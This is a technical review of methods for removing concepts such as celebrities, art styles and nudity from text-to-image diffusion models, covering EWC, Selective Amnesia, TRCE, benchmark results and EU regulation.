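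Suppose that one weight has a Fisher value of 10 and another a value of 0.1, that $\lambda$ is 50, and that training moves both by 0.1. The first weight adds $25 \times 10 \times 0.1^2 = 2.5$ to the loss, and the second adds $25 \times 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.025$. The second weight would have to move by 1, ten times as far, to add as much to the loss as the first. If changing either weight helped the new task equally, training would therefore mostly change the second. The uniform penalty that Kumari and colleagues tried when they raised the training loss would be the same for equal changes to either weight.

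Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with an equal penalty on every weight, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the pixels of every picture in a different fixed order. Ordinary training on the second task ruined the network's accuracy on the first. The equal penalty reduced this loss of accuracy but kept the network from learning the second task properly, whereas with EWC it learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC again greatly reduced forgetting and made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

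The importance scores are rough, however. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to store for an image generator, so EWC keeps only the diagonal entries and ignores how weights work together. If a picture depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes nothing, yet the diagonal version still penalises the change. If both rise by 0.1, the diagonal version gives only half the penalty that the full matrix would. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that the field's most common way of calculating these values is even cruder than the usual shortcut, the empirical Fisher. Van de Ven and colleagues consider it very hard to estimate a weight's importance correctly, because a deep network's behaviour depends on its weights in such a complicated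 way.

### Generative replay

Replay protects old abilities by mixing old examples into the new training data. If nobody has kept the old examples, a generative model can produce substitutes. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, paired a classifier with an image generator trained to imitate all the data seen so far. For each new task, the classifier trains on the loss

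$$r\,L_{\text{new}} + (1-r)\,L_{\text{replayed}}$$

where $r$ is the share of new data. The generator supplies the replayed pictures, and the previous version of the classifier labels them.

On shuffled digits, this classifier kept almost all its accuracy on every earlier task. Replaying random noise did not help, so the replayed pictures have to resemble the old data. Shin and colleagues also trained a chain of five classifiers. Only the first saw real digits, and each of the others learned from its predecessor's generated digits. The first classifier reached 98.81% accuracy and the fifth reached 98.56%.

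Van de Ven and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be training a good generator on complex data, especially task by task. A text-to-image model mostly avoids this problem because it is already a good generator. Before the edit begins, it can generate images of the concepts it should keep. Concept Ablation's optional regularisation term already uses such images for one concept, the anchor, while Selective Amnesia uses them for a broad sample of concepts.

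### Deriving the objective

Let $D_f$ be the pictures of the target, which the model should forget, and $D_r$ all the others, which it should remember. Bayes' rule relates the weights that suit all the data to the weights that suit $D_r$ alone:

$$\log p(\theta'\mid D_f, D_r) = \log p(D_f\mid\theta') + \log p(\theta'\mid D_r) + C$$

The constant $C$ collects everything that doesn't depend on the weights. EWC uses the same equation in the usual direction, where $D_f$ would be the new task. Heng and Soh want weights that suit $D_r$ alone, so they rearrange it:

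$$\log p(\theta'\mid D_r) = -\log p(D_f\mid\theta') + \log p(\theta'\mid D_f, D_r) + C$$

The second term on the right describes which weights are plausible given all the data. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the original weights $\theta$ came from training on all the data, so the term should be highest near them. Like Kirkpatrick and colleagues, Heng and Soh use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution with a Gaussian centred on $\theta$. Its width in each direction depends on the Fisher information, and its logarithm is the EWC penalty with a minus sign:

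$$\log p(\theta'\mid D_r) \approx -\log p(D_f\mid\theta') - \lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2 + C$$

Maximising this makes pictures of the target less likely and keeps the weights close to their old values, above all the important ones.

In this derivation, the Fisher values cover all the data, including the target. A weight that matters only to the target can therefore have a high Fisher value, and the penalty then discourages the change needed to forget the target. If $\lambda$ is too high, the model should retain some of the target.

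A Gaussian around the old weights is also a thin summary of everything the model could draw. In early trials, Heng and Soh found that the model gradually lost concepts it was meant to keep. They therefore added $\log p(D_r\mid\theta')$ to both sides of the equation. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes $2\log p(\theta'\mid D_r)$ minus $\log p(\theta')$, the logarithm of how plausible the weights were before any data. If all weights start out equally plausible, that last term is a constant, and dividing by two gives

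$$\log p(\theta'\mid D_r) \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[-\log p(D_f\mid\theta') - \lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2 + \log p(D_r\mid\theta')\right] + C$$

The new term, generative replay, rewards the model for still being able to generate the concepts in $D_r$. It uses images from the original model in place of the real data.

### Replacing a likelihood that training cannot lower

The first term in the brackets is meant to lower the likelihood of the target's pictures, but diffusion models provide only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Apart from constants and weighting, the ELBO is minus the squared error in the predicted noise. Ordinary training raises the ELBO, and a high ELBO guarantees a high likelihood because the log-likelihood can never be below it. But lowering the ELBO does not necessarily lower the likelihood. If a picture has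 a log-likelihood of −100 and an ELBO of −105, training can push the ELBO down to −500 while the log-likelihood stays at −100.

Heng and Soh tried lowering the ELBO anyway, on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a simpler kind of generator that also trains by raising an ELBO. They wanted a VAE that drew MNIST digits to forget the 0. It kept drawing zeros, and the other digits became much worse even though training replayed them. Kumari and colleagues had failed in a similar way when they raised the training loss.

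Heng and Soh then turned the problem into one that training can solve. They choose a surrogate distribution $q$, the pictures that should replace the target, and raise the likelihood of those pictures for the target's prompt. For a diffusion model, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c_r,t)\rVert^2\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2$$

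In the first term, $x_t$ is a noisy surrogate picture and $c^*$ is the prompt that names the target. In the second, $x_t$ is a noisy replay picture and $c_r$ is the prompt that produced it. The first term is the same as the noise-based variant of Concept Ablation, which pairs a picture of an ordinary cat with the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat". Selective Amnesia adds the protection in the other two terms.

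### What the theorem guarantees

Raising the likelihood of clowns for the prompt "Brad Pitt" is not the same as lowering the likelihood of Brad Pitt, so Heng and Soh prove a link between the two. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the target's pictures. Theorem 1 assumes that the original model has learned the data perfectly, so that $p_\theta = p$, and that $q$ differs from $p$. Let $\theta_q$ be the weights that maximise the likelihood of the surrogate pictures. Then, on average over pictures $x$ of the target,

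$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log p_{\theta_q}(x\mid c^*)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log p_{\theta}(x\mid c^*)\right]$$

The proof is short. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ inside the averages turns the left side minus the right side into

$$D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_\theta) - D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_q})$$

The first divergence is zero because the original model fits perfectly. The second can't be negative, so the difference is zero or less.

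Corollary 1 adds the assumption that the model with weights $\theta_q$ reproduces the surrogate perfectly. Then the difference equals $-D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, and the further the surrogate is from the target, the less likely the target's pictures become. Heng and Soh conclude that uniform noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, is a good surrogate when the user doesn't need a sensible picture.

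Theorem 1 rules out an increase in the average log-likelihood of the target's pictures, but it does not show that training on a surrogate causes a useful decrease. The last step of the proof uses no property of $\theta_q$ and would work equally well for random weights, because no model can give those pictures a higher average log-likelihood than one that has learned their distribution perfectly. Only the corollary quantifies the decrease.

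That size applies to weights fitted to the surrogate alone. Selective Amnesia also trains on the penalty and the replayed pictures, and either can keep the model from reaching $\theta_q$. At the weights where training ends, the inequality still holds under the same assumption, but the decrease could be zero or more.

Even a definite decrease in log-likelihood could leave the target in many pictures. Suppose an edited model draws Brad Pitt exactly as before in half of its pictures and a clown in the other half. The average log-likelihood of the Pitt pictures falls by $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the inequality holds even though the removal has failed.

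The assumption of a perfect fit is less troublesome, because $p$ can be defined as the distribution of pictures the original model generates for the target's prompt. The theorem then concerns the model's own pictures of Brad Pitt instead of real photographs, and those are the pictures a developer wants to stop. If $p$ described real photographs instead, and the surrogate were closer to it than the original model, training could make the target more likely. For example, if the divergence between $p$ and the original model were 3 and that between $p$ and the surrogate were 2, the average log-likelihood would rise by 1.

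### Forgetting a digit and an airplane

In the smallest experiment, Heng and Soh made the VAE forget the digit 0, with uniform noise as the surrogate and $\lambda = 100$. A separate classifier gave the images generated for 0 an average probability of 0.967 of being zeros before the edit and 0.058 after it, below the 0.1 expected from guessing among ten digits. The classifier's uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose from 0.103 to 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.30. The other digits remained recognisable.

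They then removed the class "airplane" from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and varied the settings. The table gives the FID for the nine other classes, along with precision, which measures how realistic the generated pictures are, and recall, which measures how much of the variety of real pictures they cover. The last column is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a picture made for the airplane label shows an airplane.

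| Setting | FID | Precision | Recall | Airplane probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| Trained on the nine other classes only | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – |
| $\lambda = 1$, with replay | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| $\lambda = 10$, with replay | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| $\lambda = 50$, with replay | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 |
| $\lambda = 100$, with replay | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
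| $\lambda = 10$, without replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

Replay matters most. Without it, the FID rose from 9.08 to 126 at the same penalty strength, and the other classes were visibly damaged. The penalty alone, which relies on a local approximation around the old weights, could not preserve those classes during 20,000 training steps.

A weak penalty also hurt image quality, though far less. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 halved the FID. Raising it further to 100 hardly changed the quality, but the classifier became more certain about the airplane pictures, with entropy falling from 1.47 to 1.07. Heng and Soh take this as a sign that the model retained some information about airplanes, as expected when the penalty also protects weights used to generate the target.

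Selective Amnesia does not compare the EWC penalty with a uniform one, and the smallest $\lambda$ it reports is 1. The experiment shows that a penalty helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the Fisher values, which take the most computation.

At $\lambda = 10$ and above, the edited model has a better FID than a model trained from the start on the nine classes alone, even though that model should be the upper limit. Precision rose while recall fell, so the edited model had probably become better at a narrower range of pictures. Heng and Soh suspect slight overfitting. The airplane probabilities of 0.700 and 0.737 are also odd, since neither a weaker penalty nor a lack of replay should make the target harder to forget. Heng and Soh saw no obvious difference between the pictures for $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. A classifier trained on real photographs can label noise arbitrarily,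 so these probabilities may reflect the classifier more than the generator.

On STL-10, which has larger images than CIFAR-10, the airplane probability fell from 0.987 to 0.019. The side effects were larger here, with the FID for the other classes rising from 14.5 to 18.0 and recall falling from 0.796 to 0.713. Heng and Soh attribute the lost variety to having only 5,000 replay images. They expect that using more would help, but did not test this.

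### Forgetting a celebrity in Stable Diffusion

For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, Heng and Soh proceeded in four steps.

1. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 varied prompts, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew 5,000 pictures from them.
2. The program used these pictures to calculate the Fisher values and kept them for replay.
3. The same model drew 1,000 surrogate pictures of the ordinary middle-aged man or woman who was to replace the actor.
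4. Training ran through the surrogate pictures 200 times with $\lambda = 50$. It changed all layers of the denoiser and left the autoencoder alone.

They then made 1,000 pictures of each actor, 20 from each of 50 new prompts, and ran a detector that recognises 2,306 celebrities. The score in the table is the average probability that a detected face belongs to the removed actor.

| Model | Pitt: pictures without a face | Pitt: score | Jolie: pictures without a face | Jolie: score |
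|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.1% | 0.005 | 11.9% | 0.033 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |

Selective Amnesia produced the most faces, even more than the original model, perhaps because it was trained on many pictures of ordinary people. It also had the highest detector scores after removal. The detector scores only pictures with a face, which understates ESD's lead at removal. If a picture without a face counts as zero, the averages for Pitt are 0.013 for ESD-x and 0.071 for Selective Amnesia.

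Selective Amnesia's Pitt scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.193, more than twice the mean. According to the detector, most faces barely resembled Pitt, but a few resembled him strongly. Heng and Soh inspected the five highest-scoring pictures and judged that only one might pass for him. They also think Safe Latent Diffusion scored low because its faces were distorted and the detector couldn't recognise them as anyone. Both judgements are plausible, but they come from the method's developers, who did not ask independent viewers.

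Selective Amnesia produces usable pictures of a person, which a photographer's website might prefer, but competing methods remove concepts more thoroughly, which might suit the actor's lawyer better. Heng and Soh also found that their method handled specific concepts, such as a person, better than diffuse ones, such as nudity.

### Leakage to similar people

Removing Angelina Jolie from the model also slightly changed its pictures of Jennifer Aniston, an effect Heng and Soh call concept leakage. They suspect that the model links the two because both are women of similar ethnicity. When they trained only the cross-attention layers, pictures of Aniston looked as accurate as the original model's.

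However, the narrower edit extended less well to prompts that don't name the target, such as the one about *Maleficent*. Heng and Soh therefore recommend training all layers when the removal should cover indirect prompts, and only the cross-attention layers when protecting similar people matters more. Gandikota and colleagues made the same distinction between their two versions of ESD. Heng and Soh's evidence is thin, because they looked at sample pictures of three other celebrities on a stage and describe their observation about indirect prompts as anecdotal.

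### What it costs

Training took about 20 hours on four A6000 GPUs, using up to about 40 GB of memory on each. Heng and Soh had not optimized the training for efficiency, and in preliminary experiments they got similar results in 6 hours on two GPUs. Even the faster version takes 12 GPU-hours for one celebrity, compared with about five minutes for Concept Ablation.

Heng and Soh identify calculating the Fisher values as one of the method's computationally demanding parts. The ELBO of a diffusion model is a sum over all denoising steps, so an exact calculation for 5,000 pictures and 1,000 steps would take five million gradient computations. Sampling only some of the steps reduces this number but makes the values less accurate. Training also requires storing the Fisher value and the old value of every weight.

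Later work on EWC could avoid the need to compute Fisher values separately. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces them with the squared gradients that common training software already accumulates. In three continual-learning tests, this substitute worked slightly better than the Fisher values, and both worked much better than a penalty that treats all weights alike. In these tests, the network learned a series of distinct tasks and was always told which task it was performing. Using the method on a published image generator would also require the accumulated squared gradients from its original training, which developers often do not release with the weights.

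*Designing to Forget* (Zheng, Tai and Yeh, 2026) presents an image generator that takes training examples as an extra input whenever it generates an image. An operator can make it forget a class by deleting that class's examples from the input, without changing the model's weights. On CIFAR-10 the generator reached an FID of 7.04 to 7.71, compared with 7.28 for an ordinary diffusion model. But generating 1,000 images took 52 seconds with 10 examples as input and 1,486 seconds with 1,024, compared with 42 seconds for an ordinary model. The approach also requires a model built for it and access to the training data, so it can't help a developer who must edit Stable Diffusion as it is.

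### What later comparisons found

Heng and Soh never measured how well the edited Stable Diffusion drew ordinary, unrelated subjects. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this for seven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They removed ten celebrities, ten artists' styles and ten cartoon or game characters, one at a time, and tested each removal with about 10,000 prompts written by a language model.

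To measure harm to related concepts, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target in CLIP's embedding space, generated ten pictures for each word, and counted how many showed what the word named. The table compares Selective Amnesia with Concept Ablation because they gave both methods the same anchors: "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman", "painting", and "animated character". The original model's FID on everyday captions was 13.2.

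| | Original | Concept Ablation | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities: target still present | 62.8% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Celebrities: related words drawn correctly | 48.2% | 42.9% | 9.9% |
| Celebrities: FID | 13.2 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Styles: target still present | 63.8% | 41.3% | 19.9% |
| Styles: related words drawn correctly | 69.8% | 67.6% | 12.7% |
| Styles: FID | 13.2 | 13.3 | 26.9 |
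| Characters: target still present | 68.3% | 33.0% | 16.3% |
| Characters: related words drawn correctly | 57.8% | 55.2% | 19.9% |
| Characters: FID | 13.2 | 13.2 | 26.3 |

Selective Amnesia removed more in every category, but it damaged other concepts so much that some of the removal may just reflect a weaker model. After it forgot Van Gogh, none of ten pictures for "Manet" matched the prompt, compared with nine out of ten after Concept Ablation. After it forgot Taylor Swift, the model could no longer draw a rapper, and after it forgot Mickey Mouse, it could no longer draw a king. Moon and colleagues also compared each edited model's pictures for everyday captions with the original model's, and found an FID of 21.6 for Selective Amnesia and below 5 for each of the other six methods.

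The celebrity results count most against the continual-learning approach. Concept Ablation has no term that protects unrelated concepts, yet with the same anchors it removed celebrities nearly as well as Selective Amnesia and preserved far more. It usually changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer, and here it trained for 400 steps. Selective Amnesia in its standard form trains all layers of the denoiser for 200 passes over 1,000 pictures. Limiting which weights can change, and for how long, seems to have protected the model better than Selective Amnesia's penalty and replay did.

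These findings are consistent with the good results on CIFAR-10. A ten-class model that forgets one class has only nine to remember, and 5,000 pictures can show each of them hundreds of times. Stable Diffusion can draw a practically unlimited range of subjects, and most of them never appear in the pictures replayed from 5,000 varied prompts. Only the Fisher penalty protects those subjects, and the CIFAR-10 run without replay showed that it protects little by itself.

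The comparison is limited because Moon and colleagues kept the original settings for every target. A developer might do better by adjusting $\lambda$, stopping earlier, replaying pictures of the target's neighbours or training only cross-attention, but testing these changes would be slow. Each removal in the comparison took more than 476 hours on a single A6000, almost six times the GPU-hours that Heng and Soh reported for their slower run, while the other methods each took about two and a half hours or less. Averaged over nine measures, including running time, Selective Amnesia ranked last of the seven methods.

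## Removing nudity, violence and other harmful content

Text-to-image models often produce nudity and violence from prompts that mention neither, whereas an artist's style or a celebrity's face usually appears because the prompt names the person. A prompt that names a painter known for nudes may produce nudity, and one that mentions a battle may produce violence, because the model has learned these associations.

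Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "japanese body". A detector found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average, but in over 75% of those for Japan. The training data had the same skew. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" in CLIP's space, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for all the countries. The model had learned to associate a nationality with nudity, and an edit that only changes its response to the word "nude" would not remove that association.

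Harmful content also has no clear boundary. Nudity comes in degrees, whereas a picture either shows Grumpy Cat or it doesn't. The weakest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion may leave a nude in an oil painting unchanged, the medium setting tends to add a bikini, and the strong setting tends to add something like a dress. The developer has to decide which of these counts as a successful removal.

### The I2P prompts and how researchers count images

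I2P stands for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski and colleagues chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They described these with 26 keywords. For each keyword, they searched lexica.art and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images. The site matches search terms to the images, so the collection includes prompts whose wording doesn't suggest inappropriate content. After the researchers deleted duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained. An automatic rating classed only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would let almost all through.

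Researchers usually count inappropriate pictures with two programs, the nudity detector NudeNet and Q16, a classifier that recognises a wider range of inappropriate content, including violence. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet found exposed genitalia. Of the pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, 39% were inappropriate. The figure was 35% for the sexual prompts, 43% for the violent ones and 52% for the shocking ones.

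Later researchers changed most of this procedure. Heng and Soh generated one picture per prompt and counted body parts, so a single picture could count several times. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested nudity removal on only the 931 sexual prompts and counted pictures. It also set NudeNet's detection threshold at 0.45, compared with Heng and Soh's 0.6, and a lower threshold makes the detector flag more. Results are therefore comparable only within one experiment. In *TRCE*, even the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 34.69% on sexual prompts with NudeNet and 54.5% with Q16.

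### The 2023 comparison on nudity

To remove nudity with Selective Amnesia, Heng and Soh trained the model to draw "a person wearing clothes" when given the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" or "sexual". Like Gandikota and colleagues, they changed only the layers outside cross-attention. They tested five models on I2P and on 1,000 pictures for the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The table lists the exposed body parts NudeNet detected.

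| Model | I2P: female breasts | I2P: female genitalia | Explicit prompt: female breasts | Explicit prompt: female genitalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 295 | 23 | 1,389 | 453 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 (filtered data) | 154 | 14 | 685 | 201 |
| Selective Amnesia | 83 | 16 | 245 | 27 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 42 | 1 | 351 | 115 |
| ESD-u | 26 | 1 | 55 | 5 |

Filtering the training data only halved breast detections in both tests, so some nudity probably passed the filter. On I2P, Safe Latent Diffusion left 14% of the original model's breast detections and Selective Amnesia left 28%, but Selective Amnesia did better on the explicit prompt, leaving 18% compared with Safe Latent Diffusion's 25%.

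Heng and Soh attribute their method's weaker result on I2P to nudity being a "global" concept, one that many prompts can evoke indirectly. They found that most of the prompts that still produced nudity contained no explicit term but mentioned artistic styles or figures associated with it. This explanation is consistent with how they trained the model, using only four words for the target, but it doesn't explain why ESD-u, which changed the same layers, did best in both tests. Heng and Soh suggest that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion benefit from combining a diffusion model's noise predictions directly, which Selective Amnesia does not do. They also found that ESD tended to draw pictures unrelated to the prompt, which a nudity detector counts as successes.

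The detector made mistakes too. It flagged female genitalia in 16 of Selective Amnesia's I2P pictures, but only ten showed any. It often classified male breasts as female, so the figure of 83 is too high. Heng and Soh report these corrections only for their own method, and the other rows may contain similar errors. Correcting the genitalia count would not change the ranking, because ten is still far more than the one detection each for Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD-u.

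### Editing the meaning of the whole prompt

TRCE ("Towards Reliable Malicious Concept Erasure") targets harmful meaning that no single keyword carries. Stable Diffusion's text encoder fills the unused places at the end of a prompt with copies of an end marker, whose vectors summarise the whole prompt. Chen and colleagues showed this with a prompt for a photo of a person without clothes. When they set the attention to every end marker to zero, the model drew the person clothed. Leaving one or two markers active brought the nudity back.

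The method first edits the response to the text and then the denoising itself.

1. GPT-4o lists 20 synonyms for the harmful concept. The program puts them into 15 sentence templates, which gives 300 prompts, and pairs these with safe prompts of the same form, using a phrase such as "a person wearing clothes".
2. A least-squares calculation like UCE's produces new matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. For the first end marker of a harmful prompt, they should give the output that the old matrices gave for the end marker of its safe counterpart. A second sum in the calculation protects other prompts.
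3. The original model starts 100 pictures from harmful prompts, and the program stores the noisy latents from the first half of each run. For such a latent, a frozen copy of the original model makes one prediction strongly guided towards the safe concept, $f_{\text{safe}}$, and one strongly guided towards the harmful concept, $f_{\text{unsafe}}$.
4. Training moves the edited model's own prediction $\hat\epsilon$ towards the safe side by lowering

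$$\max\left(\lVert\hat\epsilon - f_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\hat\epsilon - f_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert^2 + m,\ 0\right)$$

The margin $m$ is 0.01. Suppose each prediction is a single number, with $f_{\text{safe}} = 0.2$ and $f_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.8$. If the model predicts 0.7, the loss is $0.25 - 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.25$, and training pushes the prediction down. If it predicts 0.4, the expression inside the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and training does not change the prediction. TRCE only requires the prediction to be closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one, whereas ESD trains the model towards one exact value. This gives a model trained with TRCE more freedom to keep the rest of the picture.

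TRCE's last stage changes only layers that process the image, so it can also act on prompts that the first edit missed. Another loss term keeps predictions made without a prompt close to their original values. This fine-tuning takes about five minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU. TRCE works on early denoising steps, where a small change can prevent the final image from being harmful, whereas MACE concentrates on late ones.

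Chen and colleagues compared TRCE with several earlier methods, including RECE, which repeats UCE's calculation several times. The first column of figures gives the share of the 931 sexual prompts whose pictures showed nudity. The FID compares the pictures that the edited and original models produce for everyday captions.

| Method | Pictures with nudity | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
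|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 34.69% | – | 30.97 |
| ESD | 31.15% | 12.18 | 31.21 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 17.29% | 16.04 | 29.78 |
| SPM | 12.57% | 10.50 | 30.85 |
| UCE | 8.16% | 13.64 | 30.92 |
| MACE | 7.09% | 17.44 | 28.84 |
| RECE | 6.34% | 14.21 | 30.79 |
| TRCE | 1.29% | 12.08 | 30.71 |

The number of pictures containing nudity fell from 323 to 12. TRCE changed everyday pictures less than UCE, MACE and RECE did, but more than SPM did. The result for ESD contradicts the 2023 comparison, in which ESD-u removed more than 90% of the breast detections on I2P. Chen and colleagues probably ran a different variant, such as ESD-x, which acts mainly on prompts that name the target. If so, their results are little guide to how ESD-u would have performed.

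In further tests of TRCE's first stage, the results depended on which vectors the calculation edited and on the range of wording it covered. When it edited only the keyword vectors, 22.8% of pictures still showed nudity, compared with 5.05% when it edited the end marker. The figure was 19.87% with one synonym instead of 20, and 25.03% with one sentence template instead of 15. Using 50 synonyms removed no more nudity on I2P than using 20, and it damaged everyday pictures more. Fine-tuning the denoising steps alone left nudity in 13.86% of pictures, while using both stages left it in 1.29%.

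Chen and colleagues chose several of these settings by comparing results on the same I2P prompts they used for the main test, so the 1.29% is probably somewhat optimistic for prompts they had not tried. All the figures come from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and may not hold for newer models such as FLUX.

### Violence and the other categories

Chen and colleagues also removed all seven I2P categories from one model, using 40 synonyms instead of 20 and 300 denoising runs instead of 100. The table shows the share of pictures that Q16 flagged for three categories. The figures for UCE, ESD and RECE come from the earlier RECE paper, so they have no matching measure of damage.

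| Method | Violence | Shocking | Sexual | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 40.1% | 42.1% | 54.5% | – | 30.97 |
| UCE | 23.3% | 19.2% | 16.2% | – | – |
| ESD | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.4% | – | – |
| RECE | 14.2% | 9.7% | 8.6% | – | – |
| MACE | 6.9% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 56.33 | 21.66 |
| TRCE | 3.0% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

Every method left a larger share of the violence than of the sexual content. UCE, for example, left 58% of the original rate for violence and 30% for sexual prompts, and TRCE left 7% and 3%. Violence may be harder to remove because it has no single visible feature comparable to bare skin. A fight, a wound and a burning house look very different, and it is less obvious what a safe version of each would be.

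MACE's low rates of harmful content are misleading. With all seven categories removed, its CLIP score on everyday captions fell by almost a third, so its pictures often no longer matched the prompt. It produced less violence partly because it had become worse at following prompts in general.

TRCE's low rates are also puzzling. Schramowski and colleagues regard Q16 as overcautious and estimate that its false-alarm rate roughly equals the share of pictures it still flagged under their strongest setting, 14% for violent prompts. If they are right, Q16 should still flag far more than TRCE's 3.0% of pictures from a model that removed only the violence. Either Chen and colleagues configured Q16 differently, or TRCE also removes harmless details that the classifier associates with violence. Human viewers could settle this by comparing pictures from before and after the model was edited.

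### Ordinary pictures of people

A model fine-tuned to remove nudity should still be able to draw swimmers, wrestlers, a mother nursing a baby or a patient in surgery. The usual measures can't confirm this. Chen and colleagues calculated their FID and CLIP scores from MS-COCO captions, which describe street scenes, animals and meals as well as people. After TRCE removed sexual content, the average CLIP score was 0.26 lower than the original model's. Every picture's score could have dropped slightly, or the scores of about one picture in forty, perhaps all the pictures of beaches, could have dropped by 10 points.

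A direct test would be to generate pictures of lightly dressed people in ordinary situations with the original and edited models, then have viewers check whether the edited model still follows the prompt.

NudeNet also detects bare feet, which are harmless, so Heng and Soh's counts of them hint indirectly at what else each method removes. For the prompt "a photo of a naked person", NudeNet found 116 bare feet in the original model's pictures, 105 after Selective Amnesia, 56 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 35 after ESD-u. Some feet disappear because the model adds shoes. But the large drop for ESD-u fits Heng and Soh's observation that ESD often produces a picture of something else entirely, while Selective Amnesia usually still produces a picture of a person.

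Removal can also leave more nudity in pictures of some groups than of others, which a single average for the whole test would not show. With Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting, the share of explicit pictures fell to 12.0% for "japanese body" and to 9.25% on average over all 50 countries. The gap was far smaller than before, but countries with more nudity before the change still tended to have more after it, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

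### Content that is harmful only in combination

Some pictures are harmful even though each part is acceptable on its own. Kumari and colleagues removed one such combination, "kids with guns", using "kids" as the anchor. They consider the removal successful because the CLIP score for "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

The fall shows that the pictures resembled guns less on average. It doesn't show how many still contained one, because Kumari and colleagues didn't count them or report how pictures of kids without guns score. Suppose that every original picture showed a gun and that the edit either removed the gun completely or left the picture unchanged. If a picture without a gun scores $g$, the share of pictures that lost their gun is

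$$\frac{0.60-0.52}{0.60-g}$$

If $g = 0.52$, the edit removed every gun. If $g = 0.50$, one picture in five still shows a gun, and if $g = 0.45$, almost half do. A CLIP score for the model's ordinary pictures of kids would have given $g$, and an object detector could have counted the guns directly.

The published scores also cover only prompts that name the combination. A prompt about a child soldier can imply a gun without mentioning one, just as many I2P prompts don't mention nudity. TRCE's training on many synonyms and sentence forms might help, but Chen and colleagues applied it to whole categories, not combinations.

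### Developers' choices and the European Union's ban

In 2022, before researchers had published ESD or Concept Ablation, developers used other safeguards. Schramowski and colleagues report that some kept their image models private, some offered them only through a service with guardrails, and others filtered the training data before publishing a model. Applying Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion v2.0, which was trained on filtered data, reduced inappropriate pictures more than either measure did alone.

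Schramowski and colleagues nevertheless advise against deleting all such material from the training data, because their method works only if the model has learned what to avoid. ESD and TRCE also require this, because they use the original model's predictions for the harmful concept as a guide.

European Union law now requires some safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, it adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the act, and these have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns intimate material made without the consent of the person shown, and the other child sexual abuse material. Both cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

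The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the provisional deal that lawmakers reached in May, which prohibits selling systems made for nudification or systems without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. A company that offers a general image model in the EU therefore has to take precautions, even if it doesn't intend the model to be used this way. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) also reports that the ban covers services with insufficient protection, and adds that it doesn't affect legal nudity.

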